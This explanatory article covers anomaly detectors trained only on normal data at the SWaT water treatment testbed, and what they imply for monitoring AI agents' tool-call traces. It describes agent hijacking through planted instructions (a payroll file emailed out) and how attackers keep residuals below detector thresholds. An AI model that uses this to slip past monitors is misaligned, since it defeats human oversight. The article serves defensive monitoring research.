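# Anomaly detection trained only on normal operation: the industrial control record and what it implies for monitoring AI agents

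## Industrial control systems, AI agents and learning from normal behaviour

Anomaly detection is the search for events that do not fit an established pattern. In security work it often uses normal-only training, in which engineers fit a model to records of a system's ordinary operation, without examples of attacks, and set it to raise an alarm when later behaviour departs from those records. Researchers have tested this method on industrial plants for about a decade, especially on one small water treatment plant in Singapore. More recently, some have begun testing related detectors on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model operates other software.

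An industrial control system consists of the computers and field equipment that run a physical process, such as purifying water or distributing electricity. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) divides into sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or circuit breaker, carries out the command and changes the process, and the sensor then takes a new measurement. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the same program repeatedly. Many plants also keep a historian, a database that logs readings and commands as they occur.

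Attacks on these systems are few but serious. Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021) describe the best known in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research*. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked 984 centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. In December 2015 attackers disconnected 30 substations of a Kyiv power distributor for three hours. The TRITON malware, found in 2017 after an unplanned shutdown at a Saudi petrochemical plant, reprogrammed the plant's safety controllers.

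Old industrial plants are hard to retrofit with encryption and authentication, the obvious way to secure traffic between devices. In *SoK*, a review of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) point out that industrial equipment stays in service for up to 30 years and that much of it lacks the processing power for cryptography. Wolsing (2026), in a doctoral dissertation on the field, gives the difficulty of retrofitting as the reason for turning to detection. A detector only monitors traffic, so operators can add one without modifying the machinery.

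### Why the detectors learn from normal data

A detector can learn from labelled examples of attacks or from records of the plant operating normally. Examples of attacks are hard to get. Nobody can safely stage an attack on a working plant, and Conti and colleagues note that companies hesitate to share their logs, which may reveal trade secrets or weak points. Logs from a working plant would also lack reliable labels. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* that in a real facility one can at best assume which stretches of the record contain a fault or an attack.

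Detectors trained on examples of attacks can also miss new kinds of attack. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) describes a neural network trained on both normal and attack records from the Singapore plant. It caught more than 99.93% of the attacks it had been trained on, with no false alarms, but could not detect new ones. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested this more systematically by removing particular types of attack from the training data of published industrial detectors, then testing the detectors on those types. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. An attacker can choose any combination of devices, values and timing, so no set of examples can be complete.

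Records of normal operation, by contrast, accumulate automatically, because a plant logs its own behaviour day and night. That behaviour is far more stable than office network traffic, because physics and a fixed control program constrain how the readings relate to one another. Raman and colleagues therefore treat detection as a one-class problem, in which the model draws a boundary around normal operation and flags whatever falls outside it. Lamberts and colleagues give the simple example of a tank whose inlet valve is never open in normal operation once the water has reached its maximum level. A program can extract that rule from the log, and an attack meant to overflow the tank will break it however the attacker got into the network.

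An engineer could write the same rule by hand from the plant's control program, but the program is often unavailable. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) report in *SRLR* that several state-owned operators they worked with classify their controller code as confidential, and that vendors withhold some of the core logic even from the plants that use it. An outside security firm may therefore have little more than the log to work from.

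The experiments of Kus and colleagues are evidence against training on attacks, but none of this shows that a normal-only detector would have caught the attacks that the others missed. The researchers also say that detectors trained only on harmless data generally detect less and raise more false alarms, because a harmless event that never occurred in the training period looks just as strange as an attack.

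### The SWaT testbed and its dataset

Most of the evidence comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down working plant that produces about five gallons (19 litres) of purified water a minute. It belongs to iTrust, a security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page, Singapore's Ministry of Defence paid for the plant, which went into commission on 18 March 2015. Mathur and Tippenhauer's *SWaT* (2016) explains that the plant's designers built it so that researchers could attack it and test defences, and gave each of its six stages its own controller.

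| Stage | What happens | Examples of tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw water enters a tank | LIT-101 (tank level), P-101 (pump) |
| 2 | Sensors check water quality; pumps add chemicals | AIT-202 (acidity), P-203 (dosing pump) |
| 3 | Fine membranes filter the water | LIT-301 (tank level), DPIT-301 (pressure difference) |
| 4 | Ultraviolet lamps destroy remaining chlorine | LIT-401 (tank level), UV-401 (lamp unit) |
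| 5 | Reverse osmosis removes inorganic impurities | FIT-501 (flow), PIT-501 (pressure) |
| 6 | Clean water goes to storage; a pump washes the stage 3 filter | FIT-601 (flow), P-602 (pump) |

A tag is one recorded sensor or actuator. The letters in its name give its function (LIT for a level transmitter, FIT for a flow meter, MV for a motorised valve, P for a pump), and the first digit gives its stage. Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, count 51 tags, 25 for sensors and 26 for actuators.

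In December 2015 Goh and colleagues ran the plant continuously for 11 days and logged all 51 tags once a second, which gave 946,722 records. They launched attacks only in the second part of the run. At one record a second, the normal part lasted about 138 hours, or just under six days, and the 449,919 records of the attack part cover 125 hours, or a little over five days. These durations do not quite match descriptions of the dataset, which give seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks.

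Papers also report different sizes for the normal part. Zhou and colleagues use 495,000 records and Kim and colleagues use 480,800. According to iTrust's dataset page, also titled *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the centre offers the normal data with or without the first 30 minutes, when the plant was draining a storage tank. This accounts for some of the difference, and the remaining gap is about four hours. The tanks started empty and took five to six hours to fill, so trimming the start-up is a plausible explanation. The choice matters for a detector trained only on these records, because a plant filling from empty behaves differently from one in steady operation.

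The team carried out the attacks by intercepting data packets on the plant's network and replacing the values in them. In one attack, they raised the reading of LIT-301 to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded to the apparent surplus by running a pump, and the real water level fell below its low mark, which would eventually have damaged the pump. In another, they held the reading of LIT-101 at 700 mm for 12 minutes with pump P-101 off, to make the first tank overflow. The readings from that tank then took nearly two hours to settle. The dataset's labels follow the logged start and end of each attack, so much of this settling period is labelled "normal".

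*DKD-KAN* (2026) reports that 54,621 records in the attack part fall inside an attack, which is 12.14% of that part, or about 15 hours. Attacks lasted from around two minutes to nine and a half hours, according to Kim and colleagues' figure for the longest, so that one attack supplies over 60% of the attack records.

Sources differ on the number of attacks. iTrust lists 41, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses that figure. Kim and colleagues count 36, because they exclude five attacks that had no physical effect and so could not be detected in the readings. Goh and colleagues also give 36, and *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) repeats it. Of those 36, 26 targeted one device in one stage, and only four targeted several devices across several stages. Three pairs of attacks were so close together, with gaps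 of 0, 1 and 42 seconds, that Kim and colleagues could not tell the two attacks in each pair apart. Merging each pair leaves 33, and papers that count 32 have presumably merged or dropped one more. A report of 29 detected attacks is therefore hard to interpret without the total.

SWaT appears in 9.0% of the papers that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed, more than any other public dataset of physical readings, and the 2015 recording is still in use in 2026. iTrust has since released other datasets, but they are short or contain few or no attacks. The July 2019 release, for instance, has three hours of normal operation and one hour with six attacks. Lamberts and colleagues object more fundamentally that the team never repeated an attack. Each attack therefore provides only one detection or miss, which cannot show how reliably a detector would catch the same attack again.

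### How to read a detector's results

Suppose a detector watches 1,000 cases, of which 20 are attacks. The figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches (16 of 20, or 80%). Precision is the share of alarms set off by real attacks (16 of 65, or about 25%). The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that set off an alarm (49 of 980, or 5%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks (2%). Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.38 in this example.

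Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, three alarms in four are false, because normal cases far outnumber attacks. The same detector's precision falls as attacks become rarer. High precision is therefore much easier to achieve in SWaT's attack period, where the base rate is 12%, than in a plant that may go years without an attack.

All of these except the base rate also depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly picked attack gets a higher score than a randomly picked normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator still has to choose a threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a tolerable one exists.

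At SWaT, a "case" can mean one second of the log or one whole attack. For an AI agent, it can mean one action or one session, and results are comparable only if they use the same unit.

### AI agents and their traces

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent connects such a model to tools such as a file system, a mailbox, a database or a web browser. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the response to the model, which writes the next call, until the task is done. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studies agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard interface.

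The ordered record of calls, arguments and responses is the agent trace. A very short one might look like this:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file | path: payroll.csv | the contents of the file |
| 2 | send_email | to: an outside address; body: the contents of the file | message sent |

Zavrak uses a session like this, a read followed by an email, to illustrate data theft. The same two steps could be legitimate if the user had asked the agent to send the payroll to an outside accountant. In a hijacked session, the agent would instead be following instructions that an attacker had planted in a document or web page. Both sessions use the same tools in the same order. They differ in the email address and in what the user wanted, and the trace may not record the latter. Network monitoring looks for odd patterns in the size and timing of traffic, but Zavrak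 points out that attacks on agents mostly change the content of the calls, not these features.

An AI agent resembles an industrial plant's control system, though this comparison is an inference. A controller receives readings and sends commands, much as an agent receives responses and sends calls. The false reading from LIT-301 led the controller to run a pump when it should not have. Zavrak's list of attacks includes a similar case, in which a compromised tool returns a false answer to a safety check and the agent then makes the wrong decision. Like the industrial researchers, Zavrak assumes that harmless records are available for training, though the detectors in that paper also learn from labelled attacks.

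Industrial control systems and AI agents differ in what counts as normal. SWaT records the same 51 columns every second, and one of the dataset's stated assumptions is that the controllers' firmware does not change. An agent trace is mostly text and has no fixed length. Zavrak uses two main collections of traces. One involves 34 different tools, and the other involves 2,084, with only two or three calls in a typical session. An agent's operators may also replace its model, rewrite its instructions, connect a new tool or give it a new sort of task, and any of these can change its normal behaviour with no attacker involved.

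A method built for repetitive machinery could monitor AI agents, whose tasks and software keep changing, only if two conditions held. Hijacked sessions would have to stand out from the ordinary variation among legitimate ones, and a model of normal behaviour would have to stay accurate long enough to be worth fitting.

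## How a log of normal operation becomes an alarm

To build a detector, engineers scale the readings in a log of normal operation, cut the log into short windows and fit a model that forecasts or reconstructs the readings. Once running, the detector compares the model's output with the real readings, combines the differences into a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Even seemingly minor choices in this process, such as how to average the errors, can determine which attacks the detector finds.

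Kim and colleagues describe these choices for a SWaT detector that caught 29 of 36 attacks, so their design is useful to follow from start to finish.

### Preparing the log

In *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2018) drop the first 16,000 of SWaT's 496,800 normal records, about four and a half hours, because the plant had not yet settled. This leaves 480,800 records, the same number that Kim and colleagues use. Engineers may also drop tags. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) remove the tags for seven pumps whose recorded state never changed, which leaves 44 tags.

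A normal-only detector treats everything in its training log as normal, so if the log contains an unnoticed attack, the detector learns to treat similar attacks as normal. Ozbek and colleagues measured this effect by adding attack records to the training data of 11 detectors, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the normal records. Performance fell most for detectors that compare a new record with its nearest neighbours in the training data. It fell fairly little for several simpler statistical models, and the neural networks were in between.

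The tags also need a common scale. A tank level runs to hundreds of millimetres and acidity to single digits, while the log records a pump's state as 1 or 2. Without scaling, a trivial error in the tank level would outweigh a serious one in the acidity. Kim and colleagues use min-max scaling:

scaled value = (reading − training minimum) / (training maximum − training minimum)

If a tank level stayed between 500 and 800 mm during training, a reading of 650 mm is scaled to 0.5 and a faked reading of 1,100 mm to 2.0. Errors are therefore measured relative to the range each tag covered in training, so a tag that barely moved then will produce a large error as soon as it moves a little further.

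How the data are scaled can matter more than which model is used. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) tested a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal windows without forecasting. Its F score was 20–30% when the attack data were scaled with the mean and variance of the training data. The score rose to almost 80% when they were scaled with their own mean and variance. A detector in a running plant could only approximate the second method, because calculating the mean and variance of the whole attack data set requires readings that have not yet arrived.

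### Cutting the log into windows

An abnormal record often looks normal by itself. *LSTM for Model-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a tank that drains at a rate proportional to the square root of its water level. The paper's model receives only the state of a valve, open or closed, and forecasts the outflow. When the valve stayed shut for too long, the first abnormal outflow readings were still within the normal range. Detecting them required a model that accounted for how long the valve had been shut. The network had developed an internal value that tracked the water level without receiving any level readings.

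Kim and colleagues therefore use sliding windows. Each window covers 100 consecutive seconds and starts one second later than the previous one, so the training log yields 480,701 overlapping windows. Other SWaT detectors use windows ranging from a few records to 200 seconds.

Longer windows give the model more context but make the timing of an alarm less precise. Fährmann, Damer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lightweight Long Short-Term Memory Variational Auto-Encoder for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* that their detector flags the whole window no matter where in it the anomaly occurs. With a window of *w* records, the alarm can be off by up to *w* − 1 records in locating the start of the anomaly.

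### Rebuilding and forecasting

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, got their best results by compressing the input to half its size. Without this compression, the network could copy every window exactly, whether it was normal or not.

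Suppose two flow meters on one pipe always give matching scaled readings. Normal records are pairs such as (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), so the network needs to store only one number for each pair. If an attacker fakes one meter's reading and the record becomes (0.9, 0.1), the closest matching pair is (0.5, 0.5). The residual is 0.4 on both meters, although the attacker changed only one.

A predictor forecasts the next record from earlier ones, and the software compares the forecast with the actual record. Unlike an autoencoder, a predictor does not receive the record being tested as input, so it cannot reproduce an attack by copying that record. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applies both kinds of model to SWaT, using predictors to capture how readings change over time and autoencoders to capture how sensors vary together.

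Kim and colleagues' detector has an encoder and a decoder, like an autoencoder, but it predicts future values instead of reconstructing its input. Its sequence-to-sequence network comes from machine translation, where an encoder condenses a sentence and a decoder writes it out in another language. Here the encoder condenses the first 90 seconds of the window, and the decoder receives the next nine seconds and forecasts the hundredth second. An attention mechanism gives the decoder access to the encoder's intermediate states, which made the forecasts more accurate.

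The hint can make attacks harder to detect. Kim and colleagues say its last second is almost identical to the second the model has to forecast, which helps bring the error close to zero. Shalyga, Filonov and Lavrentyev (2018) warn in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* that a model predicting such a short time ahead tends to copy the latest values. Most readings change slowly, so copying gives small errors even during an attack.

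Forecasting further ahead can make an attack easier to detect. Suppose a tank should be rising by 0.5 mm a second but is falling at that rate instead. A model that copies the last reading is wrong by only 0.5 mm, the same error as in normal operation, while a good forecast made 50 seconds ahead would be wrong by 50 mm. Shalyga and colleagues' best model leaves a gap of 50 seconds between its 200-second input and its four-second forecast. Kravchik and Shabtai also tried forecasting further ahead in their 2019 study, and detected more attacks but got more false alarms. In a long attack, the gap eventually stops helping because the input itself consists of attack data.

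Kim and colleagues first tried a single model for the whole plant, but the pattern of errors differed too much between stages, especially in stage 2. They then trained one model per stage and left out stage 6, which has only two tags. As a result, probably no model can detect a mismatch between a pump in one stage and a tank level in the next. Kravchik and Shabtai's 2019 results support this concern, since modelling related tags together gave more complete detection than modelling each tag alone.

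### LSTM, convolutional and PCA models

Kim and colleagues build their network from long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which process a window one record at a time and carry a memory forward. Learned gates control how much of that memory the network keeps. A convolutional network slides small filters along the window, so one filter can detect a pattern, such as a valve opening, wherever it occurs. Kravchik and Shabtai found in 2018 that convolutional networks beat recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, and were smaller and faster to train.

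Principal component analysis (PCA) rebuilds records without a neural network. It finds the directions in which normal records vary most and keeps only some of them. If the columns of a matrix *V* hold the kept directions, the rebuilt version of a centred record *x* is *xVVᵀ*. To capture changes over time, engineers can join several consecutive records into one before applying PCA.

In Kravchik and Shabtai's 2019 comparison, PCA applied to windows of seven records had an F1 score of 0.879 on SWaT, higher than their autoencoder (0.844) and their earlier convolutional network (0.871). They suggest that PCA did well because many of the relationships between SWaT's tags are linear, the only kind PCA can represent. Shalyga and colleagues compared three types of neural network and got F1 scores from 0.796 to 0.812, with the simplest type scoring highest. These scores are calculated over individual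 seconds, so one very long attack dominates them, but they give little reason to choose a more elaborate model.

### From residuals to a single score

A residual is the gap between a tag's reading and the model's value for it. Some tags are harder to predict than others, so a residual of 0.05 may be routine for a noisy sensor but very unusual for one whose reading hardly changes. Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 detector subtracts the tag's average residual from each new one and divides by the standard deviation of that tag's residuals. Shalyga and colleagues give more weight to tags that are easy to forecast.

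Inoue and colleagues use a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible state of a pump or valve, and a mean and variance for each sensor. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to what happened, so a reading far from the forecast counts for less when the network also forecast a wide spread. Because the score uses probabilities instead of residuals, it doesn't require measuring an "error" between two valve positions.

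The detector then has to reduce dozens of residuals to one number. The obvious method is to take their mean, but this can hide a single bad component. Kim and colleagues use the 4-norm:

*D* = (*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + … + *d*ₙ⁴)^(1/4)

where *dᵢ* is the residual of tag *i* and *n* is the number of tags. Raising the residuals to the fourth power makes large ones count far more than small ones.

A hypothetical plant has 50 tags, each with a residual of 0.02. When an attacker tampers with one sensor, its residual rises to 0.40 while the other 49 stay at 0.02.

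| Way of combining | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.020 | 0.028 | 1.4 times |
| 4-norm | 0.053 | 0.400 | 7.5 times |
| Largest residual | 0.020 | 0.400 | 20 times |

The tampered sensor's error has grown twentyfold, but the mean has risen by less than half. The mean would be just as high if all 50 residuals had risen to 0.028, which might happen on a slightly unusual but harmless day. A threshold on the mean that is high enough to avoid false alarms on such days will also miss the attack. Using a separate model for each stage reduces the problem, since in a stage with ten tags the same tampering would raise the mean from 0.020 to 0.058.

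Averaging errors across tags can delay an alarm. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes a SWaT attack on AIT-504, a sensor in stage 5, using a detector that averages the squared residuals of all tags. The error on AIT-504 alone was too small to set off an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and their errors had risen too. Fährmann and colleagues average twice, over the tags and then over the records in the window, which further reduces the effect of a brief error on one tag.

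When large residuals get more weight, one noisy sensor can set off the alarm by itself. Shalyga and colleagues tried raising residuals to different powers and chose the sixth. They found that low powers missed short anomalies and very high ones raised more false alarms. Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 detector gives all the weight to the largest normalised residual.

### Smoothing and CUSUM

Even a good model makes large errors for a second or two, for instance when a pump switches on slightly earlier than forecast. Shalyga and colleagues smooth the score with a moving average that gradually gives older values less weight. In one of their examples, a false alarm disappears when the weight of a past score halves every ten steps. Smoothing also delays alarms slightly. Kravchik and Shabtai instead require the score to stay above the threshold for a minimum time.

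Both methods can miss an error that is small but persistent. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a much older technique from factory quality control that adds such errors up. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives a one-sided version, written here with *C* for the running total:

*C*(*k*+1) = max(0, *C*(*k*) + *r*(*k*) − δ), starting from *C*(0) = 0

At each step *k*, the detector adds the residual *r*(*k*) to a running total and subtracts an allowance δ, set so that the total does not keep growing in normal operation. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, then resets the total to zero. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period before an attack does not delay the alarm.

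Suppose the normal residual is 0.02, the allowance is 0.03 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The CUSUM total stays at zero in normal operation. If an attack raises the residual to 0.05, a detector that looks at each second separately, with a threshold of 0.10, will never raise an alarm. The CUSUM total grows by 0.02 a second and triggers an alarm after 26 seconds. A single spike of 0.40 adds only 0.37, and the total falls back to zero over the next 37 seconds. But an attacker who can keep the residual at or below 0.03 will never trigger the CUSUM alarm.

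In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) calculate how far an attacker could push a system without setting off CUSUM. They compare this with the result for a test that uses one measurement at a time, to quantify the advantage of also using past measurements.

Inoue and colleagues describe an earlier LSTM detector that applied CUSUM to each sensor in the first stage of SWaT. It caught nine of ten attacks, with four false alarms. Kravchik and Shabtai tried CUSUM in 2018 but dropped it because their own rule gave better results and needed only two settings for the whole plant, while CUSUM needed two for every tag, or 102 in total.

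### How Kim and colleagues decide on an alarm

CUSUM also raises repeated false alarms if the normal error rises permanently above the allowance, because the total keeps climbing to the threshold. Kim and colleagues faced this in stage 2, where the error on one chemical sensor, AIT-201, began to grow partway through the attack recording and never came back down. They devised a rule based on changes in the error instead of its absolute level.

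The rule first adds up the values of *D* in a short window, leaving out the few largest. Although the 4-norm lets a single bad tag stand out, this trimming keeps a single bad second from dominating the sum. Kim and colleagues can ignore isolated seconds because every SWaT attack lasted for minutes. An AI agent can leak a file in one call, so trimming would probably be a mistake there, though this is an inference.

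The next step compares a series of neighbouring window sums. *H* is their 90th percentile, the level that only the highest tenth exceed, and *L* is their 20th percentile. The alarm score is:

*S* = min(*H* / (20*L*), 1)

The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 0.3, which means *H* is more than six times *L*. Kim and colleagues describe the percentiles, the 20 and the 0.3 as settings that depend on the dataset.

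Suppose the window sums are 1 in normal operation and 10 during an attack. Once more than a tenth of the sums under comparison come from the attack, *H* becomes 10 while *L* is still 1, so *S* is 0.5 and the alarm sounds. Once more than four-fifths come from the attack, *L* also becomes 10, *S* falls to 0.05 and the alarm stops, although the attack is still going on. The alarm sounds a second time after the attack ends, while the comparison includes both high and low sums.

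This explains why Kim and colleagues see high scores at the start and end of attacks. In attack 41 the error grew slowly and then fell quickly, so the score was high only at the end. An alarm at that point may come too late for an operator to prevent damage. An error that rises slowly enough might never make *H* six times *L*.

### Setting the threshold

With no attacks to learn from, engineers usually set the threshold from the model's errors on normal data. Shalyga and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the training errors, so 1% of normal operation, or more than 14 minutes a day, exceeds the threshold before any smoothing. Fung and colleagues use the 99.95th percentile, which reduces this to about 43 seconds a day. They also calculate the percentile from normal records held out of training. A model tends to make smaller errors on the records it was fitted to, so a threshold based on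 those records is likely to be too low.

Kravchik and Shabtai's 2019 method starts from the number of false alarms an operator will accept on normal data. It then searches for the lowest combination of threshold and minimum duration that stays within that number. This is closer than picking a percentile to how a plant would have to choose, since its staff have to investigate the alarms.

| Detector | Model | Combined score | Protection against brief errors | Threshold |
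|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | LSTM predictor for each stage | 4-norm | Leaves out the largest values | *S* above 0.3 |
| Shalyga and colleagues | Simple neural predictor | Weighted mean of sixth powers | Moving average | 99th percentile of training errors |
| Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018 | Convolutional predictor | Largest normalised residual | Minimum duration | Chosen by experiment |
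| Fährmann and colleagues | LSTM autoencoder | Mean over tags and window | Averaging over the window | Percentile, or mean plus one standard deviation, of training errors |
| Fung and colleagues | LSTM and other neural predictors | Mean squared residual | None | 99.95th percentile of held-out normal errors |

Some detectors are trained only on normal data but still use attacks to set the threshold. Ozbek and colleagues fit their models to normal records, then choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on a separate set that includes labelled attacks. A plant that has never recorded an attack could not set its threshold this way.

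### What the score measures

The score measures how unusual the readings are compared with the training log, not damage to the plant. A broken sensor, an operator's mistake and an attack can all produce the same score.

A harmless event that is missing from the log can score as high as an attack. In SWaT, the backup pump P-102 takes over from P-101 when necessary, but it stayed off throughout the normal recording. Kim and colleagues' model therefore always forecast that P-102 would be off, and had no data from which to learn how the two pumps are connected. When an attack switched P-101 off and P-102 on, the forecast error was large and the detector caught the attack. If P-101 had broken down and P-102 had correctly taken over, the readings would presumably have looked much the same. Kim and colleagues trace several of their false alarms to another pump that never changed state in training.

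The opposite error occurs when a harmful act resembles the training data. Fung and colleagues calculate that the faked values in SWaT's attacks lay between 0.06 and 36 standard deviations from each tag's normal average. A value at the low end is practically average, so a detector could catch it only by comparing it with the surrounding readings. Inoue and colleagues report that both of their detectors detected gradual changes poorly, and that their support vector machine often flagged abrupt changes that were normal.

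Readings unlike any in the training data can still get a low score. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild records that lie arbitrarily far from all the training data. For example, a model that has learned only that the two flow meters' readings match will rebuild (5, 5) without error, even if no normal reading exceeded 1.

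Many non-linear networks can behave in the same way, because beyond the edge of the training data their units stop switching on or off and the network becomes linear. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for images that it reconstructed too accurately. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether a network had this flaw depended on the random starting point of its training, and testing on normal data alone cannot reveal it. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images before relying on a detector.

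Their experiments used images and small artificial datasets. An attacker on a plant has less freedom, because the faked readings must also make the controller do something harmful. Kravchik and Shabtai tested this in 2019 on 18 SWaT attacks that used faked sensor readings. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and adjusted the readings to stay below its threshold. The attacker could avoid detection only by giving up the intended physical effect. This is encouraging, but the researchers worked only with recorded data and could not try the altered readings on a plant. They also assumed that the attacker could not send different readings to the detector and the controller.

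Moving the threshold cannot correct both missed attacks and false alarms. If a harmless pump changeover scores higher than a carefully faked tank level, any threshold low enough to catch the attack will also flag the changeover. By inference, an AI agent's first call to a newly installed tool could score higher than the theft of a payroll file through two tools it uses every week.

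## Attacks missed at the SWaT water treatment testbed

Kim and colleagues' detector caught 29 of 36 attacks (81%) at SWaT, and they examined each of the seven it missed. Some had failed at the plant and left nothing in the log to detect. Others changed the readings, but the detector's score stayed below the threshold.

### The seven missed attacks

| Attack | What the attackers tried to do | What happened | Reason for the miss |
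|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Open valve MV-504 | The log has no column for this valve | No trace in the log |
| 14 | Keep valve MV-303 shut | The tank was already full, so the attack failed | No trace in the log |
| 29 | Start dosing pumps P-201, P-203 and P-205 | Mechanical interlocks kept the pumps off | No trace in the log |
| 13 | Close valve MV-304 | The valve did not close until later | Little effect |
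| 24 | Stop dosing pumps P-203 and P-205 | Pump P-101 was off, so stopping them changed little | Little effect |
| 19 | Fake a reading of 16 on AIT-504 | Normal readings stay below 15, so the change was small | Score too low |
| 25 | Fake a level of 1,000 mm on LIT-401 and keep pump P-402 on | The error on LIT-401 rose; the pump was already running | Score too low |

Kim and colleagues regard attacks 4, 14 and 29 as impossible to detect, so these three arguably belong with the five they had already excluded. Kravchik and Shabtai came to a similar conclusion about attacks 4, 13, 14 and 29, which their 2018 convolutional detector consistently missed. According to the attack descriptions, none of the four had its expected effect. The detector caught the other 32 of the 36 attacks. Attack 13 probably should be excluded too, since Kim and colleagues found no change in the recorded state of MV-304.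 That leaves 32 or 33 attacks detectable from the log. DAICS, a later detector, caught 33.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives indirect support. Its method ranks the tags in an attack's readings by how much each contributed to the anomaly. For attacks 4, 13, 14 and 29, one version of the method did not rank the attacked component in its top ten. The valve targeted in attack 4 is not in the data, so the method could not have ranked it.

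Attacks 19 and 25 are more informative about the detector. Kim and colleagues give the score for attack 19 as 0.15 in one place and about 0.2 in another. Under their rule, the error therefore rose to three or four times its background level, but an alarm requires more than six times. Attack 20 began 42 seconds later, set the same sensor to 255 and got the highest possible score. In attack 25, the error on LIT-401 was easy to see on a graph, yet the score was again only about 0.2. The researchers do not explain why, but their rule uses a ratio, so a background error that was already high could have kept the score down.

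*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes investigating missed attacks by checking whether the model of normal operation is out of date, whether the attacks change the residuals at all, and whether the scoring rule uses the residuals well. The miss on attack 25 looks like a scoring problem, while the residuals in attack 19 were small. Shi and colleagues caution that their method can't assign a single cause to each missed alarm.

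They also found that the same attacks can show up clearly in one model's residuals and not in another's. They applied the same measure of abnormality to the residuals of five SWaT detectors. The AUROC was 0.887 on residuals from GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation. It was 0.428, worse than guessing, on residuals from TranAD, which uses the type of neural network behind language models. Updating TranAD's record of normal residuals did not help.

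A detector can also get credit for an attack by luck. Shalyga and colleagues' detector got credit for 25 attacks, including four that Kim and colleagues missed: 19, 24, 25 and 29. But attack 29 changed nothing in the log, and the detector pointed to a tank level and a chemical sensor that the attackers had not touched, so this was probably a false alarm that coincided with the attack. The detector also identified the wrong components for attacks 24 and 25. It identified the right sensor for attack 19, but may have been reacting to attack 20, for which it got no credit.

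### How lenient the count is

Kim and colleagues count an attack as detected if an alarm sounds during it or up to 15 minutes after it ends. They allow the extra 15 minutes because a plant can take a long time to settle, as the first tank did after attack 30. But this means a two-minute attack counts as detected if any alarm sounds within a 17-minute window.

Four of the 29 detections were weak. The score reached its maximum of 1 in the other 25, but these four scored 0.65 (attack 3), 0.50 (attack 31), 0.45 (attack 35) and 0.35 (attack 21), and Kim and colleagues mark them "not sure". If they had required a score above 0.5, the detector would have detected 26 of the 36 attacks. Counting each pair of nearly continuous attacks as one hardly changes the result, with 27 of 33 detected, or 82%.

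Kravchik and Shabtai's figure of 32 detections calls for similar caution. They trained each network several times because the results varied from run to run. Their table gives attacks 25, 31 and 35 a value of 0.2, which apparently means the detector found each of them in one run out of five. If so, the values for all 36 attacks add up to an average of 29.5 detections per run, close to Kim and colleagues' 29.

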